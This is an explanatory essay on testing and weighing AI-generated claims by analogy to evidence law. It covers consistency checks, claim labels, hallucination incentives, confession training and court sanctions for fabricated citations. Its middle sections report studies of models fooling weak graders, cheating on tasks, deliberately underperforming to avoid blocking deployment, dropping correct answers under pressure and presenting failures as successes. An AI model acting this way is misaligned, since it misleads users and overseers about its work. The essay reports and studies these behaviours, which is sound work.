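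A system's earlier outputs are also evidence. Under the Jencks Act, federal prosecutors must give the defense a government witness's previous statements on the subject of the testimony. Roth would extend this idea to machines, because a fault may become obvious only when many results are compared. With an AI answer, the most useful earlier outputs may be those the user discarded. If the consultant asked his question eight times and kept the answer least favorable to the ferry company, the council should see the other seven.

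Opponents can also challenge one machine's result with another's. Before Oral Hillary's trial in New York for the murder of a 12-year-old boy, two programs analyzed DNA from under the boy's fingernail. One found no statistical support for a match with Hillary, while the other produced a result that implicated him. The judge excluded the incriminating result because the local laboratory had not validated that program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary.

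If the judge admits a machine's claim despite such challenges, jurors may need a warning. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests telling them that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

Lawyers often challenge a witness with an earlier statement that conflicts with the testimony. Rule 613 governs how they do this, and normally gives the witness a chance to explain. Rule 806 lets them do the same to an absent declarant, who can't explain. The draft note suggests treating AI output similarly.

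A language model is easier to test for inconsistency than a witness, because a user can ask it the same question in ten separate conversations. None of the answers will influence the others if the system doesn't carry memories between conversations. A witness would remember the previous answer and try to stick to it.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measurement called *semantic entropy* in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Software groups answers that have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. In the simplest version, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Suppose seven answers blame dirty fuel for nine breakdowns, two blame it for six, and one blames it for 11. The entropy is about 1.16. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed.

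High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar's team tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it would assign the higher entropy to the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy that ignored meaning and 50% for a coin toss. The method is accurate enough to decide which claims to check first, but not which are true.

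For a longer text, SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues, compares each sentence with several other answers to the same prompt. Sentences that the other answers contradict or fail to support are more likely to be false. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, by Ayush Agrawal and colleagues, applies the idea to citations. They asked a model in separate conversations who wrote a work it had cited, and the answers tended to vary more for invented works than for real ones. This kind of test would have served Schwartz better than asking whether *Varghese* was real, though looking up the case in a court database would have been better still.

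A second model can also do the questioning. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues used one model as an examiner to question another about the implications of its claim and look for contradictions. This method outperformed simpler ones on four sets of factual questions. For the ferry claim, an examiner might ask which nine entries involved dirty fuel and when the crew had last refueled before each. If the assistant can list only seven entries, there is a problem with its count of nine.

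All these methods can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It is guessing in 10 of the wrong ones, so it gives different answers when asked again. In the other 10 it repeats the same mistake, perhaps because a popular web page contains it. A consistency check flags nine of the guesses, none of the repeated mistakes, and eight of the 80 right answers. Of the 83 answers that pass, 11 are wrong. The check has lowered the error rate only from 20% to 13%, and 10 of the 11 remaining errors are repeated mistakes.

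Retrieval can make this worse, because a system that fetches the same bad page every time will probably give the same bad answer. The story about bees powering computers could easily have passed.

Asking a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses who have never met.

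Questioning can also create an inconsistency. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Repeating the question neutrally is a fairer test than asking "Are you sure?"

Even a genuine contradiction does not show which answer is right. American courts traditionally let jurors use a witness's earlier inconsistent statement only to judge whether to believe the witness, unless the witness made it under oath at a proceeding. An amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) drops the oath requirement, so that jurors can also treat such a statement as evidence of what it asserts. Carolyn Dubay, chief counsel of the rules committee staff, told the drafting committee in May that the amendment had gone to Congress on April 8, 2026, and would take effect on December 1 unless Congress intervened. The rationale for the amendment depends on the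 witness being in court to answer questions about both statements.

The older approach suits a language model better. If the assistant answers "nine" on Monday and "six" on Tuesday, the council has a reason to doubt the first answer but little reason to believe the second.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of theft, false accounting and similar offenses. The evidence came from Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software, which showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

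Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015, a screen froze at the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while the operator was recording a transfer of £8,000. The operator pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made £24,000 appear to be missing.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission criticized it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants in the Post Office's Horizon cases had great difficulty producing that evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. The Post Office also told many of these defendants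 that nobody else was having problems.

A consistency check might not have helped, since recalculating a branch's balance from the same faulty entries would give the same shortfall. Two of Roth's other safeguards would have been more useful. With access to the error logs, defendants could have looked for faults that matched their losses. Results from other branches would have shown that many people were reporting similar shortfalls.

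In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case with more than 500 claimants, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The convictions were overturned, but the presumption was still the law in early 2025. Between January and April that year, the Ministry of Justice sought views on changing it for criminal cases. The main problem with simply restoring section 69 is that prosecutors would again need proof for every routine record, however reliable the device. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers suggested a two-stage alternative. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known errors and the results of any audits. If these showed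 a serious problem, the party would have to prove that it had not affected the evidence.

This approach could work for AI systems too, but most AI research assistants would go straight to the second stage. Tests have repeatedly found errors in their answers, so anyone relying on an answer should have to show that it is correct.

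## Mark what is unsupported

After these checks, the council still can't rely on the claim that dirty fuel probably caused nine of the 14 breakdowns. It could delete the claim, but the idea may be right, and a fuel test might be worth the money. It could also keep the claim and mark it as unsupported, so that nobody mistakes it for an established fact. Courts do both with statements that lack support, depending on who makes them and when.

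### What courts do with unsupported statements

Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify about a matter only if there is evidence that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own testimony can be enough ("I was in the engine room"), and the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could believe her. She may testify that she thinks the engine stopped at about nine, even if she isn't certain. A deckhand who was ashore that day and heard about the engine failure from the engineer has personal knowledge of the conversation but not of the engine, and whether he can repeat what he heard depends on the hearsay rule. Rule 602 exempts experts, who may base opinions on facts that other people gathered.

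Lawyers have more freedom at the start of a case, because the other side may hold the evidence they need. Under Rule 11(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support or, "if specifically so identified," will likely have support after a reasonable chance to investigate. Suppose a boat owner sues a fuel supplier. His lawyer has a laboratory report showing water in the fuel, but only the supplier's emails can show whether the supplier knew about it. She can allege, "on information and belief," that the supplier knew.

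The drafters' 1993 notes to Rule 11 limit this freedom. The lawyer must still make a reasonable investigation before filing, and if the emails turn out not to support the claim, she must stop arguing it or risk sanctions.

The supplier can also mark what it doesn't know in its reply. Under Civil Rule 8(b), a defendant admits each claim, denies it, or states that they don't know enough to form a belief about whether it's true. The last response has the effect of a denial, so the boat owner still has to prove the point.

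The word "specifically" in Rule 11 is important for AI answers. Many chatbots display a general warning that AI can make mistakes, but that warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help a reader find the unsupported ones.

### Four labels for AI claims

An AI system has no personal knowledge of the ferry, so the most a label can do is show what each claim is based on. Four labels cover most cases:

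| Label | Meaning | Nearest legal counterpart | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | A cited source states the claim | A document in evidence | Open the source and compare |
| Inferred | The claim goes beyond the cited sources but builds on them | An expert's opinion | Check the sources and the reasoning |
| Recalled | The claim comes from the model's training, with no source | A claim on information and belief | Find a source before relying on it |
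| Unknown | The system has no adequate basis for an answer | A statement that a party lacks knowledge | Investigate, or ask someone who knows |

Here is how the labels would apply to a short paragraph about the ferry, one sentence per row:

| Sentence | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The island ferry broke down 14 times in 2025. | Supported | The repair log |
| Dirty fuel probably caused nine of the breakdowns. | Inferred | The repair log and an article on marine engines |
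| Crews usually change a marine engine's fuel filters every few hundred hours. | Recalled | None |
| It is unclear whether the company tested its fuel. | Unknown | Neither document mentions a test |

The labels describe the basis for a claim, not how likely it is to be true. A model can recall the capital of France without a source and almost certainly be right, and a fully supported claim may be false because its source is wrong. An inference is only as well supported as its weakest premise, so if the figure of nine also depends on the recalled claim about filters, its label should include that claim.

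Recalled claims about obscure facts are especially risky. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, because a birthday follows no pattern it could learn from other examples. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

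A false "supported" label does the most harm, because readers are less likely to check the claim. An editor can therefore label every claim "recalled" at first, and change the label only when someone attaches either a supporting passage or, for an inference, its premises. This puts the work on the person who wants to use the claim, as Rule 602 does.

### Why models guess

DeepSeek-V3 should have answered "unknown." Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers train and compare them on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave partial credit.

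They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering only above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with 60% confidence then loses 0.6 points on average, and answering with 90% confidence gains 0.6. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, it would pay to answer at anything above 67% confidence.)

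The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A threshold of 0.5, with a penalty of one point, matches the "more likely than not" standard. At 0.9 the penalty is nine points, which might suit a claim that could end the ferry company's contract. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions, since the right choice between answering and declining depends on the penalty.

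The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer instead of gaining the 0.6 its confidence implies. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because an ordinary test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Some tests outside general leaderboards already give credit for caution. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI advice to the operators of industrial plants and accepts "verify," "hold" and "escalate" as valid when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority to recommend more.

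### How often models guess when they don't know

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge and penalizes guessing. The current version of the test has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without search or other tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, such as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

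GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gets about 18 wrong (59% of the other 30) and declines about 12.

The rate alone can't show which model to use, because a model can lower it by declining almost everything. One of the lowest rates on the firm's leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as Artificial Analysis reported. It is more useful to work out the share of all questions that a model gets right and wrong, and then apply Kalai and colleagues' penalties:

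| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 53 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |

The figures for the two Gemini models follow from Artificial Analysis's published accuracy and hallucination rates. Those for Claude assume that the firm's score for this test is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, a formula that reproduces both Gemini scores to within a point. Claude ranks first if mistakes carry no penalty, Carbon if each mistake loses one or three points, and Argon if each loses nine. A model told about a heavy penalty might decline to answer more often, so the last column may understate Claude's score.

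Hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare. OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% when it launched GPT-6 Astra and lowered it to 2% the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. A gap this large probably comes from different questions and denominators. A rate measured over ordinary requests will usually be much lower than one measured over only the hard questions the model failed to answer correctly.

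The test has also changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but on an earlier set of questions. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the revised test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model guessed more.

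Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall ranking. Cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would add 2.75 points to a model's overall score, if its accuracy stayed the same. The leading models are often only a point or two apart, so developers have a real incentive to reduce the rate. But accuracy on the same test has a weight of 10%, so a developer still gains from some guesses.

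### Why courts credit admissions

Suppose the council asks the AI assistant for its source, and it answers, "I have no source for the figure of nine. I should not have included it." This admission sounds more believable than a claim that the figure is right, because people don't usually volunteer their mistakes. The law also gives admissions special treatment.

One is that parties have to answer for their own words. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party, or by its employee about a matter within the employee's job, is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. If the ferry company's manager wrote in an email that the boat broke down 14 times, the council could use the email against the company even if the manager had never seen the log. The drafters did not require evidence that the statement was reliable or that the person making it had firsthand knowledge. They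 considered this fair because, at trial, the company has no need to cross-examine itself and can call the manager to explain the email. The statement doesn't have to admit anything, so the council could also use an email boasting that the boat never breaks down.

The other reason is that people seldom tell lies that harm themselves. Rule 804(b)(3) covers a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The speaker doesn't have to be a party but must be unavailable to testify. Suppose the ferry's engineer told a friend, "I skipped the filter change in June, and that's what wrecked the engine," and has since died. He could have lost his job and faced a lawsuit for what he admitted, so a court may admit the statement. In a criminal case, if a statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability,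 other circumstances must also support its trustworthiness.

This reasoning covers only the damaging parts of a statement. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the police found cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted his own part but said that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception does not cover the parts of a confession that don't incriminate the speaker, even if the confession as a whole does. People often mix truth with falsehood, and blaming someone else can help a suspect. Similarly, if a chatbot says that "the second citation was invented, but the other three are real," its admission about the second is no reason to trust the other three.

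### Do these reasons apply to a model?

The first reason does not apply to the model, because it is not a party to the council's dispute, can't pay damages, and can't testify under oath. But its admission can matter in a case against a person. If the assistant warned the consultant that the figure of nine had no source and he printed it anyway, the council could use the warning to show that he had notice of the problem, whether or not the warning was correct.

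The second reason depends on the speaker having something to lose. A language model has no job or money, so the nearest equivalent is the reward it receives in training, where developers score its outputs and adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well. If training penalized admissions, an admission would be somewhat stronger evidence because it would go against that training. But if training rewards admissions, this reason doesn't apply, just as a confession shouldn't count as a statement against interest when police pay the suspect for it and promise never to prosecute.

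OpenAI has trained a model in roughly this way. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in. The model gets a reward for an honest report and keeps any reward it earned by cheating on the original task.

Such an admission may still be good evidence because OpenAI's training rewards honest reports, so a false admission should lose points if the grader catches it. This reasoning is closer to that of the business records exception, which covers records that people have a reason to keep accurately. The admission's value then depends on how well the grader can tell a true report from a false one.

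An admission is much weaker evidence when the user has pushed for it. Chatbots often give up correct answers when challenged, so a case may be real even after a chatbot says, "I apologize, I made up that case."

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this training, which used GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a separate message tells it to write a report on its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer.

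In one example, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts don't match. These labels could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its report, the model writes that it did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Barak and colleagues think this is because telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If the model can then prove to the grader more than 50% of the time that it cheated, confessing has a higher expected reward than trying another trick.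 This explanation is plausible for cheating that leaves clear evidence, but less convincing when a lie would be as hard to check as the original answer.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to confess to 11% of its violations (4.4/40), but if it misbehaved in 10% of cases, it failed to confess to 44% of its violations.

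OpenAI found that almost all the missed cases came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. This is reassuring about deception but less so about citations. A model that deliberately skips a search can report having done so, but one that invents a plausible legal case may have no sign that anything went wrong. Confession training is therefore likely to miss some of the errors that concern readers most.

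Barak and colleagues later tested an improved version. It was more likely to admit clearly that bad behavior had broken an instruction, whereas the untrained model had often only expressed uncertainty. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, but in most of the apparent failures the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a high score that would have kept it from being deployed. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess only to what it is asked to report. Someone checking a research assistant should therefore ask about each citation separately, including whether the system opened the source and which passage it used.

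### What silence means

If a model sometimes reports its failures, a reader may assume that an answer without such a report is sound. Courts occasionally reason this way when they treat a party's silence as agreement with an accusation that a person in that position would have denied if it were false. The inference depends on how reliably people speak up, just as the reader's assumption depends on how reliably the model reports its failures.

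Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much this varies. They took a small model that already admitted some failures and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

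Suppose two such models each solve 42 of 100 puzzles and never flag a correct answer as a failure. One flags 90% of its wrong answers, which leaves about six unflagged, so 88% of its unflagged answers are correct. The other flags 26%, which leaves about 43 unflagged, so only about half of its unflagged answers are correct. Both models would get the same score on a test of puzzle-solving alone.

Very small differences in training can greatly change admission rates. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues paused training halfway and continued it ten times from the same point, changing only the randomness in the model's later attempts. Final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, although this was the widest spread in eight such experiments. Admission rates also varied widely in a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 20 times the size of the main model, but its puzzle-solving varied more too.

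Clear rules made another behavior much more consistent. When nothing in the prompt determined whether a model should begin with "Thanks for the question," models used the phrase between 0 and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. When a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that developers who want dependable labels should train models on explicit rules for when each label applies, and test every new version. But a rule about sources will be harder to learn than one about a visible marker, because the model has to recognize that support is missing.

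### When a model's report about itself is evidence

In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the philosopher Kristina Šekrst sets two conditions for a model's statement about itself to be evidence for what it states. Under the *reference condition*, the "I" in the statement has to refer to the system producing it. Under the *causation condition*, the state that the statement describes has to help produce it. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" fails the causation condition as evidence of today's weather, because it would sound the same in sunshine.

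Šekrst studied what models state about their own consciousness and traced the wording to their training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large collection of ordinary training text, but about 2,664 times per billion in the sample conversations used to turn one model into an assistant. When asked directly whether it was conscious, the finished model answered no 23 times out of 25, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times out of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about the model's inner states, because the answers change with the framing of the question and nobody has shown that they depend on such states.

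The study covers small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and only statements about consciousness. Its results therefore don't show whether a large AI research assistant can report accurately that a claim has no source. But the causation condition is much easier to test for sources than for consciousness, because a tester controls whether the source is there.

The council could give the assistant 100 claims, 50 of them with a supporting passage, and ask which have support. If the assistant marks 45 of the 50 claims without a passage as unsupported, and only 5 of the others, its labels depend on whether a passage is present and are useful. If it marks 45 in both groups, it is using the label whether or not a claim has support. The council should repeat the test with leading questions, such as "This one has a source, doesn't it?" If the labels change with the wording, they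 fail Šekrst's requirement that a report stay the same however the question is framed.

A model's self-criticism can't replace such a test, even when it sounds insightful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to work out writers' ages from their writing, then told them the right answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. Models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, but the bias also affected its judgments the most.

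Models can also overstate their own results without being pressed. In the 20 training runs by Feng and colleagues, the models falsely presented between 9% and 28% of their failures as successes, depending on the run. The same could happen in longer work. Suppose an AI system runs 20 computer simulations of a new fuel filter for the ferry, finds a small improvement in three of them, and writes that the filter "solves the problem." Someone who read only the write-up could label that claim "supported," since the simulations were real. To choose the right label, a reader would have to compare the write-up with the results.

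## Decide who answers for the claim

Suppose the council ends the ferry company's contract because of the 14 breakdowns, and the company then proves there were only 11. The consultant blames the AI research assistant. The firm that sells the assistant blames the language model inside it, and the model's developer points to its warning that AI can make mistakes. Courts have mostly avoided this argument over AI-written filings by holding the signer responsible, whatever tool the signer used.

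### What a signature promises

Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a person without one, to sign every motion and other paper they submit to a federal court. The signer vouches for the facts and certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done before signing, so sincerely believing that a fake case is real is no defense.

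An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first send the motion to the signer and wait 21 days. If the signer withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the opponent can't file the motion with the court. This gives signers a chance to fix mistakes, but the judge doesn't have to wait and can immediately order the signer to explain a fake citation. Withdrawing a filing doesn't always avoid the cost of a mistake either. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a California case in which a lawyer tried to withdraw a motion after the other side pointed out defective citations, but the court still awarded the other side legal fees.

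Lawyers must also correct any false statement of important fact or law that they made to a court, under Model Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association, which most states follow closely. Admitting an error can reduce the penalty. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 for her unchecked AI-written brief and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case, a lawyer told the court himself that his use of AI had put errors into a brief. Judge Choe-Groves ordered him to explain but decided not to sanction him.

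### AI products have no signature

One company may develop an AI model, another may deploy it in a service, and a user may repeat what it generates. Nobody has signed anything to show who vouches for the output.

Two early rulings differed on whether a company was liable for its chatbot's false statements. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about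 C$800.

The rulings are compatible, since Air Canada had presented the answer on its own website to a customer who reasonably relied on it. But neither covers the ferry case, where a user passed a claim to a council that never saw the developer's warning. The council could settle the question beforehand with a contract that makes the consultant responsible for every factual claim in his report, however he produced it.

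### Where the checking broke down

In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over a lawyer's fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock found fabricated citations in both sides' briefs. She could not locate four cases cited by the city or two cited by Withers. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI without checking the results, and the brief bore the signature of a local lawyer who had not reviewed the citations. One of the local lawyers had previously let his colleague sign for him on documents he hadn't read.

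The city's lead lawyer had ignored her firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output. She stressed that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck." In June 2026, Aycock fined the lead lawyers $3,500 and $2,500, barred both from her court for two years, and ordered the local lawyers to pay $1,000 each. She also referred all four for professional discipline and removed them from the case, so both clients needed new lawyers.

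In another case, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, from November 2026. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

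Local lawyers elsewhere have paid much more. An Oregon lawyer owed 15% of $94,704, or about $14,200, because he hadn't taken a meaningful part in a case, which allowed a colleague to file more than 20 fake citations and quotations, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February 2026 that all five lawyers who signed one side's filings had violated Rule 11, but released one of them from further sanctions. These courts agree that not reading a draft doesn't excuse the signer, but they differ on the penalty. Reducing the penalty for lawyers who admit fault makes sense, but reducing it for those who received the draft late would be a mistake, because it would let lawyers avoid having to read drafts by never asking for them early.

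In the next case, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the failure was in the correction. The defendants reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained false citations and quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the brief, and filed a new version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The new version still cited a case about spending company money on oneself for a general principle about company managers' financial interests, which the case did not contain. When the lawyer complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate."

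Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Will ordered him to pay $2,500. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, as under the federal one, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will exempted this firm because its policy required human review and it had trained more than 200 employees.

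Judges can make the same mistakes, but Rule 11 doesn't apply to them. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He later told a Senate committee chairman that a law clerk had used Perplexity and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Wingate issued a corrected order, but the state's lawyers could not find one of the cases it cited. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit canceled the longer-lasting injunction he had since issued and gave the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). An appeal can fix a bad order, but this ruling came 15 months after Wingate's first order.

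### What courts have tried

| Measure | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | Filings that may need a closer look, if people are honest | Paperwork for everyone who used AI, including those who checked |
| Certifying that the citations are good | Careless errors, if the signer actually checks | A few minutes per citation |
| Linking to or attaching each source | Most fabricated citations and false quotations | Access to a legal database |
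| Fines and fee awards | Nothing directly, since somebody must find the error first | Extra briefs, hearings and judges' time |
| Referral to a regulator | Repeated or serious misconduct by lawyers | A separate investigation, with no effect on people who aren't lawyers |
| Ending the case | Nothing directly, but it stops a party from gaining by the filing | Possibly a good claim, which the client loses |

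Disclosure becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If 80% of filers use AI and all of them disclose it, a judge who checks only those filings saves at most a fifth of the work. A disclosure also can't show whether a citation is real.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered lawyers' responsibility for fake citations in two cases heard together. In one, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five fake cases and denied using AI. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, who headed the court, referred both lawyers to their regulators. She thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because the barrister was so junior. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes her warning that lawyers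 must use AI with "an appropriate degree of oversight." She also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone was not enough.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, then considered whether to add new rules. Its final report in October 2026 made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Under these, lawyers would not have to declare that they used AI for their arguments or name the tool, because they are already responsible for what those arguments say.

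Witnesses would face stricter rules than lawyers. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), a witness to the facts would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, so that the evidence is in the witness's own words. Experts would have to disclose such use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test it. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had exempted uses such as transcription and spell checking. The distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a legal citation without knowing who drafted it, but may have nothing to check a witness's memory against if AI has reworded it.

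The Florida Supreme Court (2026) instead replaced several local courts' rules on disclosing AI use with a statewide rule, in force since June 15. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The rule also covers people without lawyers, and courts may not add local AI disclosure requirements. A commentator in NY Daily Record (2026) thought the duty to cite real authorities accurately should go without saying. Perhaps it should, but people who represent themselves may never have learned what they promise by signing.

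The wording is also stricter than it looks, because the promise about citations isn't limited to the best of the signer's knowledge, as Florida's promise about a document's grounds is. But a real case with the right page number may count as "accurately cited" even if the brief describes it wrongly. A court would have to decide whether the "corrected" brief in *Leiske* broke such a rule.

A court can check a quotation against a copy of the opinion it comes from. Langham (2026) describes a firm that, after filing documents that contained AI errors, began to require a PDF of the court's opinion for every quotation. The PDF has to come from a court or a legal database, because the lawyers in *Mata* submitted text written by ChatGPT when they were told to provide copies.

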